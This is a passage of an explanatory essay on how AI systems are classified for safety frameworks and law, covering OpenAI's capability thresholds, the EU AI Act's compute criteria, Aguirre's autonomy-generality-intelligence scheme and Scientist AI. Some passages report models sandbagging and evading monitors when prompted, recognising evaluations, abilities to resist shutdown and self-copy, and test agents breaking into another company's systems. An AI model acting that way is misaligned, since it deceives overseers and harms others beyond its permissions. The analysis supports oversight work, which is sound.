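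One model can have several ratings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, assesses the three abilities separately. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two. GPT-6.2 Sol, the lighter model, has the same ratings except in self-improvement, where it is below High. A safety team can use these separate ratings to see which protections to strengthen, which it could not do with a single verdict on whether Astra was AGI.

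### What the tests can miss

A list of dangerous abilities only covers dangers that somebody has thought of and decided to include. OpenAI sets a threshold only if the danger meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for advanced AI to cause the harm.
- Testers can measure the relevant ability.
- The harm would be severe.
- People couldn't already cause it in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost without advanced AI.
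- It would happen at once or be impossible to put right.

These criteria could exclude some serious dangers. A system that gradually manipulated millions of voters, as in Ngo's worry about persuasion, could do enormous harm and still fail two of the five criteria. The damage might build up over years while people could still reverse it, and testers might not agree on how to measure the ability.

OpenAI also studies some abilities that don't meet the criteria, such as whether a model can carry out long sequences of actions without human direction, survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown, or undermine safeguards. These abilities come close to what other researchers mean by agency and long-term planning, but OpenAI sets no High or Critical thresholds for them. OpenAI notes that strong cyber ability combined with long-range autonomy could help a model get past the controls that OpenAI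 relies on for every other risk. Testing each ability separately could therefore miss a danger from the combination.

In *AI #197* (December 2026), the commentator Zvi argued that anyone who says AI will do only the things on a given list "is reasoning from a bad premise". His example was recent advances in breaking encryption, after which the US government and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to stronger encryption. Breaking encryption falls under cybersecurity, which is on OpenAI's list, so the example weakens OpenAI's approach less than it seems to. It is better evidence that testers can choose the right category and still fail to anticipate the method.

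Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, a tester who tries once will probably conclude that it can't do it. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 92%. Better tools can also improve a model's results, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A criminal who has months to spend on one target may be able to get a model to do things that a testing team with a deadline could not.

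Models can also underperform deliberately, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag and evade its monitors, it was able to remain undetected. This shows that the model can sandbag, but not that it does so unprompted. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi notes that the newer Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and that its scores on some biological tests fell slightly. He worries that this may be sandbagging, but a small drop could have many other causes. When testers can't rule out sandbagging, OpenAI's framework uses a conservative upper estimate.

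### Strategically superhuman agents

One could track the general ability to gain power instead of listing separate dangers. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of people at real-world strategic action. The necessary skills include predicting how people and organisations will behave, persuading them, forming coalitions, planning and acquiring resources over years, and adjusting when circumstances change. World-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen tend to have these skills.

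The essay argues that AI agents won't pose an existential risk until they are at least as good at strategy as people, and that they probably will soon after that. An agent could pose this risk without being an AGI in most senses of the term. For example, it could be very bad at handling a Rubik's Cube, because it could pay or persuade somebody else to solve it.

This standard is higher than Carlsmith's, which requires an agent to understand power and be very good at some task that brings it, but not to be a better strategist than whole groups of people. It also covers ways of gaining power that aren't on any developer's list. Its biggest weakness is vagueness, as the essay notes. A company can count the browser flaws a model exploits, but it has no comparable test of whether a model could outmanoeuvre a government over five years.

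Readers also objected that the standard rises as people's tools improve. Suppose the best groups of people score 100 at strategy, but 150 with good AI tools. An agent that scores 120 would count as superhuman only if people didn't have those tools. If the tools kept improving fast enough, no agent would ever qualify, however capable. The essay's author accepted that people might stay ahead this way but doubted it, since most methods that made people better strategists would also be available to AI. OpenAI avoids the problem by comparing its models with fixed baselines, such as the tools available in 2021.

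Another reader asked about a small agent running on a laptop with hardly any money. The author replied that strategic ability depends on the agent's situation, so this agent would count as strategically superhuman only if it had the resources to rival the most capable groups of people. A model could become strategically superhuman when somebody gave it $10 billion, without any change in its skills. Testing the model alone therefore couldn't establish its class before release.

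### Combining tests with observed effects

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows why developers who test abilities in advance still need to watch for effects. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm happened during testing, before any decision about release. OpenAI responded with strict controls on training and evaluation, and soon afterwards determined that Astra might reach Critical.

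A record of real incidents can reveal dangers that the testers hadn't listed, because it includes damage whichever ability caused it. But it is useful only for harms small enough to learn from. The first observed effect of an engineered pandemic might be millions of deaths, so even an imperfect test beforehand is far better than waiting.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement covers both abilities and effects. A model can cross it by being a superhuman research scientist, which testers could in principle establish early. A model can also cross it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), for several months in a row. If OpenAI observed that four-week pace for three months to be sure, it would already have three new generations of models.

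## Which classifications can laws and safety rules use?

Researchers can describe an AI system along as many dimensions as seem useful, but a law has to settle which duties apply to the system, and the developer, the inspector and the judge should all reach the same answer. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023), in *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, reviewed earlier classifications of AI for governance and found three basic forms. They judged whether each form fits its purpose, can be applied by non-experts, and will still work when the technology changes.

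A Switch is a yes-or-no test. One example is the engineering body IEEE's definition, which covers computer systems that make decisions by independent inference and adapt to their context. A program that only arranges information for a human decision-maker and never adapts fails the test, so the IEEE's recommendations don't apply to it. A Switch is easy to remember and use. But autonomy and adaptation are matters of degree, so any cutoff will include some harmless systems or miss some dangerous ones.

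The Ladder ranks systems, usually by the likelihood and severity of the harm they could do. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed five levels in 2018. The lowest would need no special measures, the middle ones would need measures such as transparency, prior approval or live supervision, and the highest would face a partial or complete ban. A Ladder stays useful as technology changes because it doesn't mention any particular technology. However, somebody has to estimate the risk, and a manager whose project would face extra paperwork has a reason to estimate it low.

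The Matrix describes a system in several dimensions. The OECD, for example, uses the context in which a system operates, its data, its model, and its task and output. This gives the most information and takes the most work. The dimensions also affect each other. A hospital is a critical setting, but its time-tracking software isn't critical. Even a scheme with five dimensions of four levels each has 1,024 (4⁵) combinations, far too many for a legislature to write a rule for each.

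Lawmakers can combine the three forms. Mökander and colleagues describe the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act as a Switch, which separates AI systems from other systems, followed by a Ladder, which ranks the AI systems by risk.

### How the AI Act sorts systems and models

The final Act, in force since August 2024, keeps the Ladder for AI systems. The European Commission (2026) describes four risk categories, including one for systems that need transparency rules. A system's intended purpose largely determines whether it counts as high-risk. Uses that can qualify include those in employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and the duties for these uses start in December 2027.

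According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), draft guidance from May 2026 counts a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. The guidance also limits an exemption for software that prepares a human decision. Software that points a recruiter to relevant data could qualify, but software that recommends a particular candidate would not. A tool that never acts on its own can therefore be in the same legal class as an agent.

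The Act has separate rules for models, and these make generality a legal category. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can do many different kinds of task competently, and that developers can build into a variety of other systems. The definition requires both breadth and competence but gives no numbers for either.

#### Compute as a substitute for generality

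The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concluded that nobody could feasibly list the capabilities a general-purpose model must have. The Commission uses an indicative criterion instead, with two parts:

- Training the model took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

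A common rule of thumb shows what the first part means:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data

A model with 1 billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 10 billion parameters after about 1.7 trillion. Using a single compute threshold means the Commission doesn't have to set separate limits for model size and amount of training data. The Commission included the second part of the criterion because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which the Commission thinks gives it a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output.

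Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the first draft of the guidelines set the threshold at 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that the smaller models it had used as examples were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. Academics and nonprofits had built those smaller models purely for research.

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality, so it allows exceptions in both directions. A speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP meets both parts of the criterion, because it used ten times the threshold and produces text, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A chess or weather model trained with the same amount of compute also fails the part about outputs. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the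 EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

#### Systemic risk

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of a smaller class, general-purpose models "with systemic risk", must also test the models, reduce the risks they pose, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. The provider can then argue that the model isn't among the most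 advanced. Safeguards aren't grounds for an exemption, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk rather than evidence that there is none.

Only a general-purpose model can be in the systemic-risk class. A specialised model would fall outside it even if it used 10²⁶ FLOP and was superhuman at designing toxins. The Act's rules for systems might still apply, depending on the intended purpose, but the duties to test the model and guard it against theft would not.

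#### AI agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, which ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reported on in May, creates no new legal category for AI agents. It describes an agent as typically an AI system that contains at least one general-purpose model, so the existing rules for both apply. A model's autonomy and access to tools can be decisive when the Commission considers whether to designate it as posing systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also consider how people might use them as agents.

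The Commission calls these views preliminary. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists five sets of Commission guidelines on the Act up to July 2026, none devoted to agents. The most specific new rule comes from the July guidelines on transparency. Mayer Brown reports that an agent dealing with people must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for, and must do so by default wherever such contact is reasonably likely. Disclosure helps the person dealing with the agent but doesn't limit what the agent may do.

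### Proposals that combine properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would make agency part of the classification itself. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he reads "AGI" as autonomous general intelligence and treats the three words as separate properties, each of which developers can turn up or down:

- **Autonomy:** the system can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or people could easily adapt it to do so.
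- **Generality:** it has a wide range of uses, does tasks nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

Aguirre's rules get stricter as a system has more of three properties: intelligence, autonomy and generality. AlphaFold, for example, is strong only in intelligence, and a self-driving car is autonomous but not general. If a system has one property, the developer needs no permission to train it, but authorities may require a safety case (a documented argument that the risks are acceptably low) before release. If it has two, the developer must register the training, and release requires a safety case and independent audits. If it has all three, a national authority must approve a safety plan before training begins. Aguirre would prohibit any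 model above 10²⁷ FLOP of training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use, until countries agreed to raise the cap.

Aguirre turns this Matrix into a Ladder by counting how many of three yes-or-no properties a system has. The properties allow eight combinations, but counting them gives only four levels, plus the prohibited one. As a result, quite different systems share a level. An expert-level autonomous weapon that can do nothing else has two of the properties, and so does a highly intelligent general chatbot that can't act, although an inspector would need to look for very different problems in each.

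*Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) relates risk to generality, capability and control, each measured as a quantity rather than a yes-or-no property. Control means how much the system can influence its environment and itself. Suppose Aguirre's properties had scores out of 100, with a cut-off at 70. A system scoring 69 on all three would be in the lowest class, below one scoring 71, 10 and 10. A measure in degrees would show that the first system is close to having every property. But Burden and Hernández-Orallo demonstrated their measures only on simple agents in a toy environment, and a law based on these measures would still need a cut-off.

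*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) separates two types of system only if the difference between them affects a public value such as accountability or non-discrimination. Better accuracy alone doesn't create a new class, but a change that leaves citizens unable to contest a decision does. The typology has five classes, including general-purpose systems and agentic systems. The paper criticises risk levels like the AI Act's because a single level can include both a predictive policing model and a hospital triage assistant, which differ in how well officials can explain their results and in who answers for mistakes. The five classes are meant for research on government, so they don't show how dangerous a system is.

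#### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a design instead of a set of levels in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions available to a system. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence, have no goals of its own, and be able to do little except answer questions. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is correct:

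probability of an answer = sum over theories of (probability of the theory × probability of the answer if the theory is true)

One proposed use is as a guardrail that checks another AI's planned actions. Suppose theory A is 90% likely to be true and implies that an action has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, while theory B is 10% likely and implies a 30% chance. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%. If the limit were 2%, the guardrail would block the action, whereas a system that relied only on the most likely theory would allow it.

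Scientist AI is an attempt to build a system that is highly capable and general but not agentic. Yudkowsky's objection to Ngo's planner also applies here, because somebody could connect the system's answers to software that acts on them. The design would reduce the risk that the system pursues its own goals, but its owners would still have to control who could use it and for what.

### Three systems, two verdicts

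A hypothetical protein-design model outputs only amino acid sequences and took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about as much as ESM3, a protein model from 2024. A hypothetical question-answering model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, performs at expert level in many subjects and has no tools. A hypothetical coding agent uses the same question-answering model in a harness that lets it run commands and work unsupervised for hours.

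| System | EU rules for models | Aguirre's properties | Aguirre's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-design model | Not general-purpose, so it can't be in the systemic-risk class | Intelligence only | No permission needed to train; possibly a safety case before release |
| Question-answering model | General-purpose, presumed to pose systemic risk | Generality and intelligence | Registered training, then a safety case and audits |
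| Coding agent | Same as the question-answering model, because the model is the same | All three | Approval before training, then the strictest safety case |

The EU's guidelines don't discuss protein models. Their closest example is a model of weather or physical systems, which the Commission excludes because it does only a narrow set of tasks and doesn't produce language, images or video. Aguirre's scheme allows more intervention, since a national authority could demand a safety case for a tool that helps people design toxins. But the authority would be acting on what the tool can be used for, which none of his three properties measures. A list of dangerous abilities, like the one in OpenAI's safety framework, would address such uses more directly.

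The two schemes differ most in how they classify the coding agent. The EU model rules put the main boundary between the protein model and the other two, while Aguirre's scheme adds one between systems that answer questions and systems that act. The company that sells the agent has duties under the EU's rules for systems, but these depend mostly on the agent's purpose. If the agent only maintains an ordinary website, the duties may amount to little more than disclosure. Aguirre's scheme better accounts for the damage the agent can do before anyone reviews its work.

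Aguirre's scheme, however, requires approval before training for a system with all three properties, and this agent became autonomous only after training, when somebody added a harness. His definition of autonomy covers such cases by including systems that people could easily adapt to act. But turning a chatbot into an agent takes very little code, so the question-answering model then has all three properties too, and the last two rows no longer differ.

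### Designing around a threshold

A developer who wants to avoid a rule can look for a system that complies with the rule's wording but defeats its purpose. LawAI gives an example from the 1960s, when the Outer Space Treaty banned countries from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit" and the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

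An AI developer could likewise avoid the EU's presumption of systemic risk by stopping training at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though the Commission can still designate the model. Or it could build a set of specialised models that together do as much as one general model, much like Drexler's services. This is harder to deal with, because none of the models would be general-purpose.

A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time, even if nobody tries to evade it. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every eight months. After two years, a model as capable as one that originally needed 10²⁵ FLOP would need only an eighth as much, or 1.25 × 10²⁴, which is well below the threshold. Meanwhile, the largest developers would be using far more compute than before, so a model just above the threshold might be far less capable than the most advanced ones.

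The Act allows for this by letting the Commission change the number. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still set the number at 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2026. The legal standard is matching the most advanced models, so it rises as those models improve, and a fixed figure will gradually become outdated. American officials had the same difficulty with export limits on fast computers in the 1990s.

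### Changing class after release

Even a well-chosen threshold applies to a model at one point in its development. Under the EU guidelines, another company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the question-answering model above, a third is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could train that model to operate computers using 5 × 10²³ FLOP, 1% of the original compute, and stay far below the limit. It could also add a harness, which uses no training compute.

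The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high compute limit as a benefit because it spares most businesses that adapt models from duties they would struggle to meet. The limit is reasonable when a bookshop teaches a model about its stock. It works less well when a small change turns a system that gives answers into one that acts, because the compute used to make a change doesn't measure its consequences.

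The EU rules partly make up for this by requiring the original provider to keep assessing systemic risk for as long as the model is in use, including risk from foreseeable use in agents. But the provider may not know what tools a customer has connected, and if it has published the model's parameters, it can't withdraw them. Rules on permissions, like the separate scale that Zheng and colleagues use at ExxonMobil, are better suited to changes at this stage, because the company deploying the agent decides what the agent may do.

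### Can the properties be adjusted separately?

Aguirre's scheme and Scientist AI both assume that developers can increase one property without the others. AlphaFold and self-driving cars show that this is possible to some extent, and so does GPT-3, which was fairly general but had little autonomy.

The properties may not stay separate in very capable systems. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and developers now train their best models on long tasks that reward them for acting. If nobody can build an expert-level general system without this training, almost no system will be general and intelligent but not autonomous, and the most important part of Aguirre's middle level will be nearly empty. But if Bengio and colleagues are right that a system can gain great scientific ability by learning to explain data, the level could contain some of the most useful systems.

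Aguirre's rules are stricter for systems that act, so a company that could sell either a good adviser or a good agent would have a reason to choose the adviser. This incentive would have to outweigh the higher price customers will pay for an agent, and it would have no effect in countries without the rules.

### What can a regulator check?

A property is of little use in law unless someone outside the company can determine whether a system has it, preferably before the system causes harm. The properties in these schemes vary greatly in how easily outsiders can detect them.

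| Property | When a regulator can first check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the developer's plans | Doesn't show what the compute produced |
| Intended purpose | When the provider writes its instructions and advertising | Customers may use the system for something else |
| Generality and performance | After training, by testing | Results depend on the tasks and the harness |
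| Tools and permissions | At deployment | The owner can change them in minutes |
| Goals | No reliable test exists | A system may behave differently when it recognises a test |

Laws use training compute mainly because of the first row of the table. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that it is currently the most suitable metric for identifying which general-purpose models deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with both capability and risk and regulators can express it as a number. This is a weaker claim than saying that compute measures danger.

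A crude Switch can be good enough when used this way. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a compute threshold selects 40 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones. Classifying all 40 as dangerous would mislabel 31 of them. Sending the 40 for testing is much less burdensome, because a harmless model that passes needs no further restrictions, and inspectors have 60 fewer models to examine than if they tested all 100. But nobody tests the tenth dangerous model, which is likely to be small or specialised, such as a biological design tool. A rule that starts with compute therefore needs another way to select such models, for instance by the kind of data they learned from.

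Testing the selected models helps only if the tests work, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that they do for highly capable long-term planning agents. They propose controlling the resources needed to build such agents instead. A regulator would then have to act before there was a model to test, when almost the only evidence would be compute, data and the developer's stated plans.
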